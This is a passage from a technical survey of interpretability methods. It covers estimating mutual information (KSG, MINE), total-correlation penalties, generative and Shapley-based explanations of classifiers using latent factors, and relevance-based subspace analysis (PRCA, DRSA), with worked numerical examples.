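In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) use this argument to justify rotating a language model's activations so that each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. They call the interpretation heuristic because the distance between neighbours only loosely reflects entropy.

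The argument depends on the matrix staying orthogonal. Without that constraint, halving every coordinate would lower each entropy by ln 2 without changing the dependence between them. There may also be no rotation that makes the coordinates independent, in which case the minimum only makes them as close to independent as any rotation can make them.

### Estimating mutual information from neighbours

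The estimator that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed, known as KSG, replaces the unknown densities with distances between data points. For N pairs (x, y), it works as follows:

1. Define the distance between two pairs as the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y.
2. For each pair, find the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Count the other pairs whose x is closer than r, and call this nₓ. Count those whose y is closer than r, and call this n_y.
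4. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(nₓ + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1) for each pair, and average the results.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If N is 1,000, k is 4, and 59 other pairs are within r in x and 59 in y, the contribution is almost zero, because about four pairs would be within r in both by chance. If the counts are only 20 and 20, being close in x makes being close in y much more likely, and the contribution is 2.1 nats.

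If H(X), H(Y) and H(X, Y) were estimated separately, their errors would not cancel, because neighbours are further apart in the joint space. KSG reduces this problem by using the same distance r for all three. The method also extends to several variables, where it estimates total correlation.

Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate was zero, up to statistical fluctuations, for every independent distribution they tried. They conjecture that this always holds but have no proof. They recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring dependence, and much larger values, up to about N/2, for testing independence. Preparing the data matters too. Rounded measurements produce ties, which they break by adding a tiny amount of noise, and the estimator failed on one very skewed distribution until they took logarithms of both variables. (Transforming each variable separately and invertibly leaves the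 true mutual information unchanged.)

Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that KSG converges to the true value as the sample grows, but convergence can be slow. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of x and y combined. At that rate, halving the bias takes four times as much data for two single coordinates and about a million times as much for two ten-dimensional subspaces.

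KSG is also awkward to use as a training objective, because its counts change in jumps and give no useful gradient. It is better suited to checking a basis or making decisions during training, as when Huang and Hahn merge subspaces that remain dependent.

### Training a network to detect dependence

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, does provide a gradient. Belghazi and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from another, q, by averaging ln(p/q) over p. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution p(x, y) from the product p(x)p(y). For any function T(x, y), known as a critic,

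I(X; Y) ≥ E[T] over real pairs − ln E[exp T] over independent pairs.

Shuffling the y values within a batch gives independent pairs. MINE uses a neural network for T and trains it to maximize the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)), plus any constant.

For example, suppose that x and y are fair coins that always match, so their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A critic that outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch gives an estimate of 1 − ln((e + 1)/2), or 0.38 nats. A critic that outputs the same number for every pair gives an estimate of zero, although the coins are completely dependent.

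Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, use MINE as a penalty. They want an image classifier to learn a representation z that carries no information about a known attribute c, such as an object's colour. Their objective is

min over the classifier [task loss + λ · max over the critic (estimated I(Z; C))],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training alternates between improving the critic and adjusting the classifier. They argue that this has an advantage over adversarial training, where a discriminator that becomes too good leaves the other network with almost no gradient, whereas here one can train the critic to convergence at every step. To make two learned factors independent, one can replace z and c with those factors.

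The penalty minimises a lower bound on the mutual information, so a value near zero does not certify near-independence, as an upper bound near zero would. The representation can reduce the penalty by losing its dependence on c, or by encoding c in a form that this critic does not detect. Training the critic to convergence narrows the gap between the bound and the true mutual information but may not close it. At a minimum, one should freeze the representation afterwards and train a new, larger critic on it.

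With finite data, MINE does not reliably give a lower bound either. The term it subtracts depends on the average of exp T, which can depend heavily on rare pairs. If the sample misses those pairs, the subtracted term is too small and the estimate can exceed the true mutual information.

### Penalising total correlation

Learning many factors at once calls for a penalty on total correlation. The best-known examples apply to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each input x as a random code z and reconstructs the input from it. Write q(z|x) for the distribution of codes for one input and q(z) for its average over the data. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, attribute most VAE methods for disentanglement to penalising

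TC(z) = KL divergence of q(z) from q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_J),

where J is the number of coordinates. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent.

FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real codes from codes made by shuffling each coordinate separately across the batch. The discriminator outputs D(z), its estimated probability that a code z is real. For a perfect discriminator, D(z)/(1 − D(z)) = q(z)/(q(z₁)…q(z_J)), so the average of ln(D(z)/(1 − D(z))) over real codes is the total correlation.

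With the three coins from the first section, only four of the eight possible triples occur, each with probability 1/4, while shuffling produces all eight, each with probability 1/8. For a real triple, the perfect discriminator outputs 2/3, and ln((2/3)/(1/3)) is ln 2, the correct total correlation. With an imperfect discriminator, the estimate can be too high or too low.

β-TCVAE needs no additional network. It splits one term of the ordinary VAE objective into parts, one of which is the total correlation, and gives that part a larger weight. To estimate it, the method approximates q(z) by a weighted average of q(z|x) over the examples in a minibatch, and does the same for each coordinate. The logarithm of such an average tends to have a bias, and total correlation is a difference between logarithms, so the overall error can go in either direction.

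| Method | Quantity | Main cost | Bound on the true information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and whitening | correlation | one matrix factorisation | no |
| ICA using kurtosis | distance from Gaussian | a search over rotations | no |
| KSG | mutual information or total correlation | comparing all pairs of samples, or a faster neighbour search | neither upper nor lower |
| MINE | mutual information | training a critic, repeatedly if used as a penalty | lower in theory, neither when estimated from samples |
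| FactorVAE | total correlation | training a discriminator alongside the VAE | neither |
| β-TCVAE | total correlation | comparing all pairs in each minibatch | neither |

Even a perfect penalty would enforce only independence, not disentanglement.

### What a finite sample can establish

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that the problem is not specific to any one estimator. They consider any method whose lower bound on mutual information is correct with 99 per cent probability for every possible distribution. They prove that, with probability at least 0.96, the bound it returns from N samples is at most 2 ln N + 5. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 23.4 nats, however large the true mutual information is.

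They also prove a tighter limit for when one knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. A reliable lower bound on the KL divergence of p from q then cannot exceed ln N, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. The proof replaces a fraction 1/N of q with p, which gives a mixture from which p's divergence is at most ln N. N draws from this mixture have at least a one in four chance of all coming from q, in which case they look just like samples from q. A lower bound that is reliable for the mixture therefore cannot exceed ln N for q either. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) extends the limit to when one has only samples from both distributions.

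In a simulation with 128-dimensional Gaussian variables and batches of 128 samples, McAllester and Stratos tuned each estimator to get as close as possible to the true mutual information. MINE still estimated 2.57 nats when the true value was 4.13, and 34.56 when it was 106.29. Their own estimator, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another, gave 4.19 and 104.18, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value.

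These limits concern large amounts of information, whereas someone building an independent basis hopes to find almost none. That is also hard to establish, because a finite sample can miss dependence at fine scales. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y be the fractional part of 1,000,000x. Then x determines y and their mutual information is infinite, but a plot of 10,000 samples looks like uniform noise, and KSG would return approximately zero. To rule out such cases, we must assume that the densities are smooth at the scale the sample can resolve.

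Recent tests found large errors on real data too, though such data may be less difficult. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators on data with known mutual information and found no overall winner. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and took little compute. On pairs of 16-dimensional image embeddings, KSG was never off by more than 0.01 nats, and MINE by no more than 0.02. With 512 dimensions, MINE's error was still at most 0.05, but KSG exceeded the time limit. On raw MNIST images of handwritten digits, MINE was off by 0.24 nats when the true value was 0.5. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. But compression can only preserve or reduce mutual information, so a low estimate afterwards does little to show how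 dependent the original data were.

Two other estimators failed in opposite ways on the 16-dimensional embeddings. The error of WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, equalled the true value at every level from 0 to 2.3 nats, as if it always returned zero, so strongly dependent variables would have looked independent. MINDE-J, which uses a diffusion model, was wrong by 4.06 nats when the variables were independent.

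Mutual information can be estimated accurately in high-dimensional data when the dependence comes from a few underlying dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits (2.8 nats) of information. When the dependence came from 10 underlying dimensions, a neural estimator was accurate with 256 samples. When it was spread over 100, the estimator recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 underlying dimensions, where each underlying pair had a correlation of only about 0.11, the estimate stayed far too low.

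This is a serious problem for anyone enforcing independence, because a penalty may leave behind this kind of weak, widely spread dependence. For linear models, Abdelaleem and colleagues derive a required sample size that grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions divided by the mutual information, so weaker dependence takes more data to detect.

Their protocol at least exposes some failures. It splits the data into one to ten equal subsets, estimates the mutual information in each, and checks whether the estimates follow a straight line as the subsets get smaller. If they do, it extrapolates to an infinite sample; otherwise, it reports failure. It also increases the critic's embedding dimension until the estimate stops rising. On noisy MNIST pairs, the protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3. But when there are too few samples to detect any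 dependence, the estimates stay near zero whatever the critic's size, so a flat line at zero could mean either independence or insufficient data.

Control experiments help tell these apart. McAllester and Stratos shuffled pairs of related news articles, which should have reduced the mutual information to zero, and their estimate fell from 120 bits to −2.4 bits. For a claim of independence, the more informative control is to add a known dependence. One can append a Gaussian variable to each of two learned subspaces, where the two new variables have a correlation of 0.3 and are independent of everything else. This raises the true mutual information by 0.047 nats. If the estimate does not rise, the experiment cannot rule out a remaining dependence of that size.

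## Learning latent factors with a generative model

A total-correlation penalty makes the coordinates of a VAE more independent, but it does not depend on the classifier being explained. The resulting factors may describe variation that the classifier does not use and mix together the variation that it does. One remedy is to include the classifier in the generative model's training, so that some latent factors have to explain its decisions. Another is to attribute the classifier's output to the latent factors of a generative model that has already been trained. In both cases the decoder serves as T⁻¹, turning an altered code back into an input for the classifier.

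### Factors that influence the output

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train with the classifier in the loop. They divide the latent code into K factors α, which should influence the classifier's output, and L factors β, which only help to reproduce the data. A generator g turns the code into an input X, and the classifier f assigns X a probability for each class Y. The causal graph is

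(α, β) → X → Y.

Y is the classifier's decision, not the correct label, because the aim is to explain the classifier, including its mistakes. For a classifier that detects the colour of simple shapes, α should control colour and β should control shape. α and β have the same role in the graph, so this difference has to come from training.

To measure the influence of α, they use information flow (Ay and Polani, 2008). It has the same form as mutual information, but replaces p(y | α), the distribution of Y when one observes α, with p(y | do(α)), its distribution when one sets α. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A sprinkler that has been running for a long time is evidence about the season, and therefore about rain, which also makes the pavement slippery. Turning the sprinkler on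 by hand gives no evidence about the season.

In this graph, observing α gives the same distribution over Y as setting it. Nothing causes α, and α carries no information about β because the generator's codes come from a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. So p(y | α) is the classifier's output averaged over the distribution of β, and the information flow from α to Y equals the mutual information I(α; Y).

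O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that this causal reading depends on their modelling decisions. It applies to g followed by f, where changing α changes the output, but α need not correspond to a cause of anything outside the model.

Training chooses g to maximise

I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)),

where D measures how closely the generated data match the real data. Without D, the generator could produce any input that moves the classifier, however unnatural. In the image experiments, g is the decoder of a VAE, and D is the usual VAE objective, a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. The mutual information is much easier to estimate here than between two learned factors, since Y takes only a few values and the generator supplies unlimited samples. For MNIST, each training step drew 100 values of α and 25 of β for each, and averaged the classifier's probabilities over β.

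The procedure for choosing K, L and λ is:

1. Start with no α factors and train for D alone, adding β factors until D stops improving.
2. Convert one β factor into an α factor, then raise λ until D is close to its value from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until I(α; Y) stops rising, and keep the settings from just before that point.

This keeps α as small as possible. A two-class classifier may need only one factor, because that factor can encode the classifier's whole score. The factor may then combine several things that a person would want to tell apart.

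### The linear-Gaussian case

Suppose that the data are standard normal in N dimensions and the classifier is p(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(aᵀx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is the weight vector. The generator is x = w_α α + W_β β plus noise of variance γ, with one α factor, N − 1 β factors, and every column of weights fixed at length √(1 − γ). Averaging over β and the noise gives

p(Y = 1 | α) = Φ(α · aᵀw_α / √(1 + ‖W_βᵀa‖² + γ‖a‖²)).

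The two classes are equally likely for any choice of directions, so I(α; Y) depends only on how steeply this probability changes with α. The numerator is largest when w_α points along a, and the denominator is smallest when every β direction is orthogonal to a. Orthogonal directions also reproduce the data best, so the same directions optimize both terms of the objective for any positive λ.

This example uses a = (3, −2), as in the height and arm-span model, but the two measurements are uncorrelated and there is no noise. If α controls height and β controls arm span, the multiplier of α is 3/√(1 + 4), or 1.34. If α instead controls movement along (3, −2)/√13, the multiplier is √13, or 3.61.

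The direction of α aligned with a because the data were uncorrelated and had equal variances. If height and arm span instead have a correlation of 0.8, the generator has to reproduce their covariance matrix Σ, and α can determine 3x₁ − 2x₂ completely only if its direction is Σa/√(aᵀΣa) = (0.76, 0.22). Raising α then makes the generated person taller and their arms longer, even though the classifier gives arm span a negative weight. Someone looking at the generated examples could easily conclude that long arms raise the score. The examples correctly show how high-scoring people differ from low-scoring ones, but they don't show which weights the classifier uses.

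A second toy classifier shows why λ matters. It gives a high probability only when the input's components along two orthogonal directions are both positive, and the generator has two α factors and no β factors. The information term pulls both factors towards the diagonal between the two directions, where the output changes fastest, while D pushes them apart. If λ is too small, the factors end up nearly parallel and reproduce the data badly.

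### Results on images

The 2020 experiments began with a network that distinguishes 3s from 8s in MNIST with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The selection procedure gave one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, which changed the network's decision. Changing the β factors altered features such as thickness and slant without affecting the decision. A heatmap of pixels could not separate these effects, because loops, thickness and slant all involve the same pixels.

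The second network classified Fashion-MNIST images, small pictures of clothing, as t-shirts, dresses or coats with 95.2 per cent accuracy. The procedure chose two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α factor with a random value reduced the classifier's accuracy substantially, but replacing a β factor had a negligible effect. Training rewards this pattern, so the result is better evidence that the optimisation worked than that the explanation is correct.

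O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also use I(α; Y) to bound how much of the classifier's behaviour α explains. With three classes, I(α; Y) cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and it reached 1.03. That leaves at most 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits, of uncertainty about Y once α is known. The error rate of the best guess of Y from α is at most half the uncertainty in bits, or about 5 per cent. They conclude that α explains at least 95 per cent of the classifier's behaviour. But the bound applies only to images that the generator produces. When they tested a much smaller VAE, with 8 filters per layer instead of 64, its images only weakly resembled the training data, yet α still controlled the decision and β did not.

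### Do the individual axes mean anything?

Suppose there are two α factors. Rotate them by an orthogonal matrix Q, and let the generator undo the rotation before doing anything else:

g′(α, β) = g(Qᵀα, β).

Rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged, so g′ produces the same distribution of images as g, and D is unchanged. The rotation is invertible, so I(α; Y) is unchanged too. The stated objective therefore has the same value for α₁ and α₂ as for any rotated pair, and a score for α₁ alone may mean little. Some nonlinear changes also leave the objective unchanged, such as rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin.

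The division between α and β is better determined. If Y depends only on whether α is positive, then I(α; Y) is 0.69 nats, and rotating α halfway into a β factor reduces this to 0.19. The problem also disappears when K is 1, as in the experiment with 3s and 8s, but it affects the clothing experiment.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues discuss a variant that replaces I(α; Y) with the average of the separate terms I(αᵢ; Y). Unlike I(α; Y), this average depends on the choice of axes. Since the factors are independent, the separate terms sum to at most I(α; Y). With two factors, the difference is I(α₁; α₂ | Y), the dependence between the factors once the decision is known. For example, if a painting sells when it is either beautiful or historic, learning that an ugly painting sold suggests that it is historic. Maximising the variant therefore selects the rotation that minimises this dependence.

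The table compares two bases for three simple classifiers. The data are independent standard normal variables x₁ and x₂, and u and v are the same variables rotated by 45 degrees.

| Y = 1 when | Joint information (nats) | I(x₁; Y) + I(x₂; Y) | I(u; Y) + I(v; Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| x₁x₂ > 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.39 |

In the first two rows, the variant selects the axes that match the classifier's boundaries. In the third, it selects u and v, even if x₁ and x₂ are the true factors, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the sign of their product. With a circular boundary, every rotation scores the same, so the variant can't determine the axes. The variant therefore determines the axes in many cases, but it does so by selecting factors that individually predict the output, and these may not be the factors that generated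 the data.

The encoder can also fix the axes. It outputs one mean and one standard deviation for each latent factor, so it cannot represent correlated errors between factors. Suppose an image determines α₁ to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and α₂ to within 0.5, with independent errors. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the errors correlated, and the closest uncorrelated approximation lowers the VAE's bound by 0.96 nats per image. Training would therefore favour the original axes, even though the objective in its general form does not.

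If both standard deviations were 0.1, however, the rotation would carry no penalty. The encoder can separate factors only when images determine them with different precision. That precision depends on how strongly each factor affects the pixels, not on what the factor means or how the classifier uses it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not test whether their axes are stable, so it is safer to treat α as a single subspace.

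### Shapley values for latent factors

The alternative is to leave the generative model as it is and compute Shapley values for its latent factors, as de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues did in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (2020). The players are now the coordinates of the code z(x). To find the payoff F(S) for a subset S of them:

1. Encode the input x and another input x′ drawn at random from the data.
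2. Splice the two codes, taking the coordinates in S from x and the rest from x′.
3. Decode the result and run the classifier on it.
4. Average the output over many choices of x′.

The Shapley formula then applies as usual. It would be expensive for thousands of pixels but is manageable for ten or so latent factors.

They first tested this on dSprites, a set of synthetic images that each show one white shape. The true factors are shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. In place of a trained network, they used a known rule that sorts images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half. They took the latent factors from a β-TCVAE that others had already trained. The Shapley values correctly attributed the rule's behaviour almost entirely to vertical position and scale.

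For one large sprite near the bottom of the image, vertical position had a high score and scale had a negative one. In a simplified example, suppose that small and large sprites are equally common, and that a small sprite stays out of the top half in half of all positions and a large sprite in a quarter of them. The probability that the top half is empty is then 0.375 with no information about the sprite, 0.25 if it is known to be large, and 1 if it is known to be at the bottom. The Shapley values are 0.69 for position and −0.06 for size. The value for size is negative because a large sprite is usually more likely to reach the top half.

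In this test, though, De Mijolla and colleagues rotated the latent factors by hand so that two of them matched the horizontal and vertical axes. They could choose the right angle only because they knew the true factors. An encoder has trouble finding these axes on its own, because moving a sprite sideways changes the pixels about as much as moving it up or down.

On MNIST, the rule was whether a digit contains a hole, meaning a black area enclosed by the stroke. The generative model was a JointVAE, which has a discrete factor for the digit and continuous factors for handwriting. The digit factor correctly had the highest score, because 0, 6, 8 and 9 nearly always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. However, stroke thickness and hole size remained entangled in the latent representation. Thickness should receive some of the score, because a thick stroke can fill in a hole. But the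 same coordinate also changes the size of the hole, so its score includes both effects, and no calculation with that coordinate can separate them. De Mijolla and colleagues expect this to corrupt the explanation only slightly, but do not measure the effect.

Splicing dependent factors can also produce codes unlike any the decoder was trained on. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) instead uses a generative model with an explicit causal structure and computes Shapley values for the attributes of handwritten digits using the model's generator.

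### Errors that the decoder introduces

Even with perfectly disentangled factors, the classifier is run only on the decoder's output. The latent Shapley values therefore add up to the classifier's output for the reconstruction of x, minus its average output for reconstructions of the data. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for the original image, 0.6 for its reconstruction and 0.4 on average, the scores add up to 0.2, and 0.3 of the original prediction is missing. Adding the residual back, as in TRIM, would restore the total but could make the spliced images unrealistic. One should at least report the classifier's output on both the original and its reconstruction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do something similar for accuracy, which lets readers separate the effect of removing a factor from the effect of reconstruction.

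A decoder can also leave out something the classifier uses. In another experiment, De Mijolla and colleagues computed Shapley values for Fourier coefficients instead of latent factors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier relied partly on high-frequency detail, while one trained to resist adversarial perturbations relied mainly on low frequencies. The Fourier transform is exactly invertible, so no decoder error affected this result. Because VAEs tend to blur fine detail, an explanation of the ordinary classifier in terms of VAE factors could miss part of what it relies on, and the scores would not show the omission.

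The opposite error occurs when the decoder adds something. De Mijolla and colleagues trained a network to predict which faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are labelled "attractive". They then used STGAN, an image-editing network, to change attributes such as age and hair colour. For one man, editing the attribute "young" barely changed his appearance but considerably changed the prediction. They ran the classifier on a series of edited images and concluded that the pattern was genuine. But STGAN produced those images as well, so this check cannot show whether the classifier is sensitive to age or to a faint artefact that STGAN adds whenever it edits age. Comparing real photographs or using a second editing network would be a stronger test.

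### Latent SHAP

*Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) needs only a one-way map h from an input to interpretable features, such as a network that detects smiles and earrings, and no decoder. It builds a reference set by splicing raw inputs, then records the features h(x) and the classifier's output f(x) for each. To estimate the output for a new combination of features, it averages the outputs in the reference set, giving more weight to examples with similar features. SHAP then uses these estimates in place of the classifier's real predictions.

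Their quantitative test used a logistic regression on eight inputs, with PCA as the map. Because PCA is invertible, they could compute the correct SHAP values for comparison. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and correct attributions was 0.93. It fell to between 0.78 and 0.9 when they added a small amount of noise to the features.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of score vectors but ignores their lengths, which is likely to make this method fail. In the paper's definition of the weights, each similarity lies between 0 and 1 and passes through a softmax, so the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the similarities. The closest example can have at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of the most distant one. If one example in ten matches perfectly and has output 1, while the rest have similarity 0 and output 0, the estimate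 is 0.23 instead of 1. Such estimates stay close to the overall average, so the attributions are too small and do not add up to the actual prediction.

The reference set raises another problem for images. Splicing raw inputs combines pixels from different photographs, so both networks have to process unnatural images. Using real images would avoid this but leave correlated features hard to separate. For example, if a classifier responded only to lipstick, other attributes common among people who wear it would also receive credit.

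On CelebA, Bitton and colleagues had no correct attributions to compare with, but they found that the scores agreed with the correlations between each attribute and the "attractive" label. This is weak evidence, since a method that only picked up correlations would show the same agreement. The results also depended on the background set. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important feature with 50 background examples but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

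### Diffusion models as decoders

Recent methods mostly replace the VAE with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. In a diffusion autoencoder, an encoder produces a code that guides the noise removal. The images are usually sharper than a VAE's, so less fine detail should be lost.

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) also addresses decoder error directly, by penalizing any difference between the classifier's output on an image and on its reconstruction, and by including the classifier's score in the code. It then learns directions in the latent space, with one term that makes the effects of different directions distinguishable and another that reduces the correlation between them. To rank the directions, it shifts a sample of images along each one and measures the average change in the classifier's output.

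For a classifier of male and female faces, the method identified lipstick and hair length. For breast cancer cells treated with the compound Latrunculin B, it found directions that remove the cytoplasm or draw the nuclei closer together, and Bourou and colleagues report that these changes match known effects. They also argue that the classifier's accuracy on reconstructed images indicates that the images contain no adversarial artefacts. However, the decoder could have learned such artefacts to match the classifier's scores, so agreement with the same classifier does not rule them out. Testing the images on a separately trained classifier would be more convincing.

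Even with a sharper decoder and a matching score, a method still has to choose which directions to use. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier diffusion-autoencoder methods produce only one direction per classifier. Moving along the direction for a blond hair classifier can change hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. The same problem arises when a single α factor accounts for the classifier's whole score.

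Their method, DiDAE, trains a diffusion decoder to invert a frozen image encoder, such as CLIP, and takes its directions from a separate dictionary. They consider three ways to build one:

| Dictionary | What determines the directions | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | labels for known attributes | requires labels |
| Singular value decomposition | greatest variance, as in PCA | no guarantee of meaning |
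| Sparse autoencoder | reconstruction from a few active directions | directions are not orthogonal |

None of them enforces independence. Procrustes uses labels to choose the rotation, much as de Mijolla and colleagues did by hand. It finds the orthonormal directions whose coordinates best match the labels, and has an exact solution.

To explain a classifier, DiDAE moves an image's code along one direction at a time, decodes it and checks whether the decision changes. It ranks directions by the number of changes, counting only edits verified to have moved the intended component. In one example, the classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, and the 6,144 directions came from a public sparse autoencoder. The direction that dominated the dataset represented trains in general and did not help explain the decision. The ranking instead identified a view down a receding railway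 track, with 40 verified changes, and graffiti, which researchers had already reported as a spurious cue for freight cars.

Bender and colleagues then used the edited images to retrain the classifier to rely less on the tracks. Its average accuracy across the four combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, which removes about a fifth of the errors. This improvement supports the explanation better than a plausible-looking picture would, but it is only one example. The ranking also has no conservation property, because it counts changed decisions instead of dividing up an output. Finally, checking that the intended component moved does not show that everything else stayed fixed. If the decoder tends to add gravel whenever it draws a track, the classifier may be responding to the gravel.

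## Finding the parts of a hidden layer that drive a prediction

An explanation based on generated images depends on the decoder that draws them. A basis for one of the network's own hidden layers needs no decoder, since inserting an orthogonal matrix and its transpose there doesn't change any output. The difficulty is choosing the matrix. PCA and ICA use only the activations, so they may pick out variation that doesn't affect the output. Chormai and colleagues, who split the "basketball" heatmap mentioned earlier, choose the matrix by how much each part of the layer contributes to the output. Their 2022 paper, revised in 2024, introduces two methods. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace that contributes most to an output on average. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into several subspaces, each of which should contribute strongly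 in different places.

### The relevance of a subspace

Let a be the activation, and let Uₖ be a matrix whose orthonormal columns span subspace k. The coordinates of a in that subspace are Uₖᵀa, and the part of a that lies in it is UₖUₖᵀa. These parts add up to a when the subspaces together span the layer's activation space.

Suppose LRP has already passed the output back to this layer and given neuron j a relevance Rⱼ. The next step divides Rⱼ among the subspaces in proportion to how much of aⱼ each one supplies:

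Rₖ = Σⱼ [(UₖUₖᵀa)ⱼ / aⱼ] Rⱼ.

Now write cⱼ for Rⱼ/aⱼ, with cⱼ = 0 when neuron j is inactive. The sum becomes the dot product of UₖUₖᵀa and c, which rearranges to

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc).

The vector c, which the paper calls the context vector, describes how the output responds to each activation. A subspace therefore has high relevance when the activation is large within it and the output responds in the same direction. For a linear model without a bias, c is the list of weights. In the height and arm-span model, a = (2, 2) and c = (3, −2). Their projections onto the size direction (1, 1)/√2 are 2√2 and 1/√2, and the product is 2, as before.

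Some other attribution methods give the same formula with a different c. For the method that multiplies the gradient by the activation, c is the gradient. For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, c is the average gradient along the path. Shapley values don't have this form, so Chormai and colleagues compute them for whole feature maps (each the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image) and use the LRP rule for the last step.

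Conservation follows from orthogonality. The matrices UₖUₖᵀ add up to the identity, so

Σₖ Rₖ = aᵀ(Σₖ UₖUₖᵀ)c = aᵀc = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

The relevances of the subspaces add up to the relevance of the whole layer, which still excludes any relevance that biases absorbed in later layers. The paper also proves that no subspace can have negative relevance if c is a non-negative multiple of a, because Rₖ is then that multiple times the squared length of Uₖᵀa. In a real network, a and c usually point in different directions, so one subspace can have more relevance than the whole layer while another has negative relevance.

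### One heatmap for each subspace

Because the scores Rₖ do not show where in the image the evidence is, Chormai and colleagues then attribute each Rₖ to the pixels, which gives a joint score Rₚₖ for every pixel p and subspace k. They call this a joint pixel-concept explanation, with each subspace standing for a concept. In the basketball example, one score would measure how much a pixel on a player's shirt contributes to the prediction through the subspace for outfits.

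With LRP, the second step continues the backward pass but keeps only the relevance that went through subspace k. Conditional relevance propagation, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes, does the same with selected channels of a layer. The step here instead filters by learned directions, which can combine many channels.

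The heatmaps for the subspaces add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, pixel by pixel. They can therefore show evidence that cancels out in the ordinary heatmap. For example, a pixel that scores 0 in the ordinary heatmap might contribute 3 through one subspace and −3 through another.

Applying Integrated Gradients or Shapley values twice would nest one slow calculation inside another, so Chormai and colleagues hold c fixed at its value for the current image during the second step. The heatmaps then no longer add up to the ordinary one at each pixel, though the scores still add up to the output if the network outputs zero at the baseline. The second step also has to run once per subspace, so explaining four subspaces takes about four times as much computation as explaining one.

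### PRCA as an eigenvector problem

For a single direction u of length 1, the mean relevance over a set of inputs is

E[(uᵀa)(uᵀc)] = uᵀE[acᵀ]u.

Transposing the matrix in the middle leaves this number unchanged, so we can replace E[acᵀ] by the average of itself and its transpose. The mean relevance is then ½uᵀΣu, where

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

To maximise the mean relevance while keeping the length of u at 1, we subtract ½λ(uᵀu − 1) and set the derivative to zero. This gives Σu = λu, so u must be an eigenvector of Σ, and its mean relevance is λ/2. PRCA takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or the top d eigenvectors for a subspace of d dimensions. A standard solver finds them without a random starting point.

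If c equals a, Σ becomes 2E[aaᵀ] and PRCA reduces to uncentred PCA, which is PCA without first subtracting the mean. Σ then has no negative eigenvalues, but it often has some when c differs from a. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to twice the layer's mean relevance, so if some are negative, the positive ones must add up to more than that. The top few PRCA directions can therefore appear to explain more than 100 per cent of the output.

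### When PRCA includes something the model ignores

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with means of 3 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.1. If the output is the second coordinate, then c = (0, 1) for every input. Σ then has rows (0, 3) and (3, 2), and its eigenvalues are 1 ± √10, or about 4.16 and −2.16.

| Direction | How one would find it | Its mean relevance | Mean relevance of its complement |
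|---|---|---|---|
| (0.585, 0.811) | PRCA | 2.08 | −1.08 |
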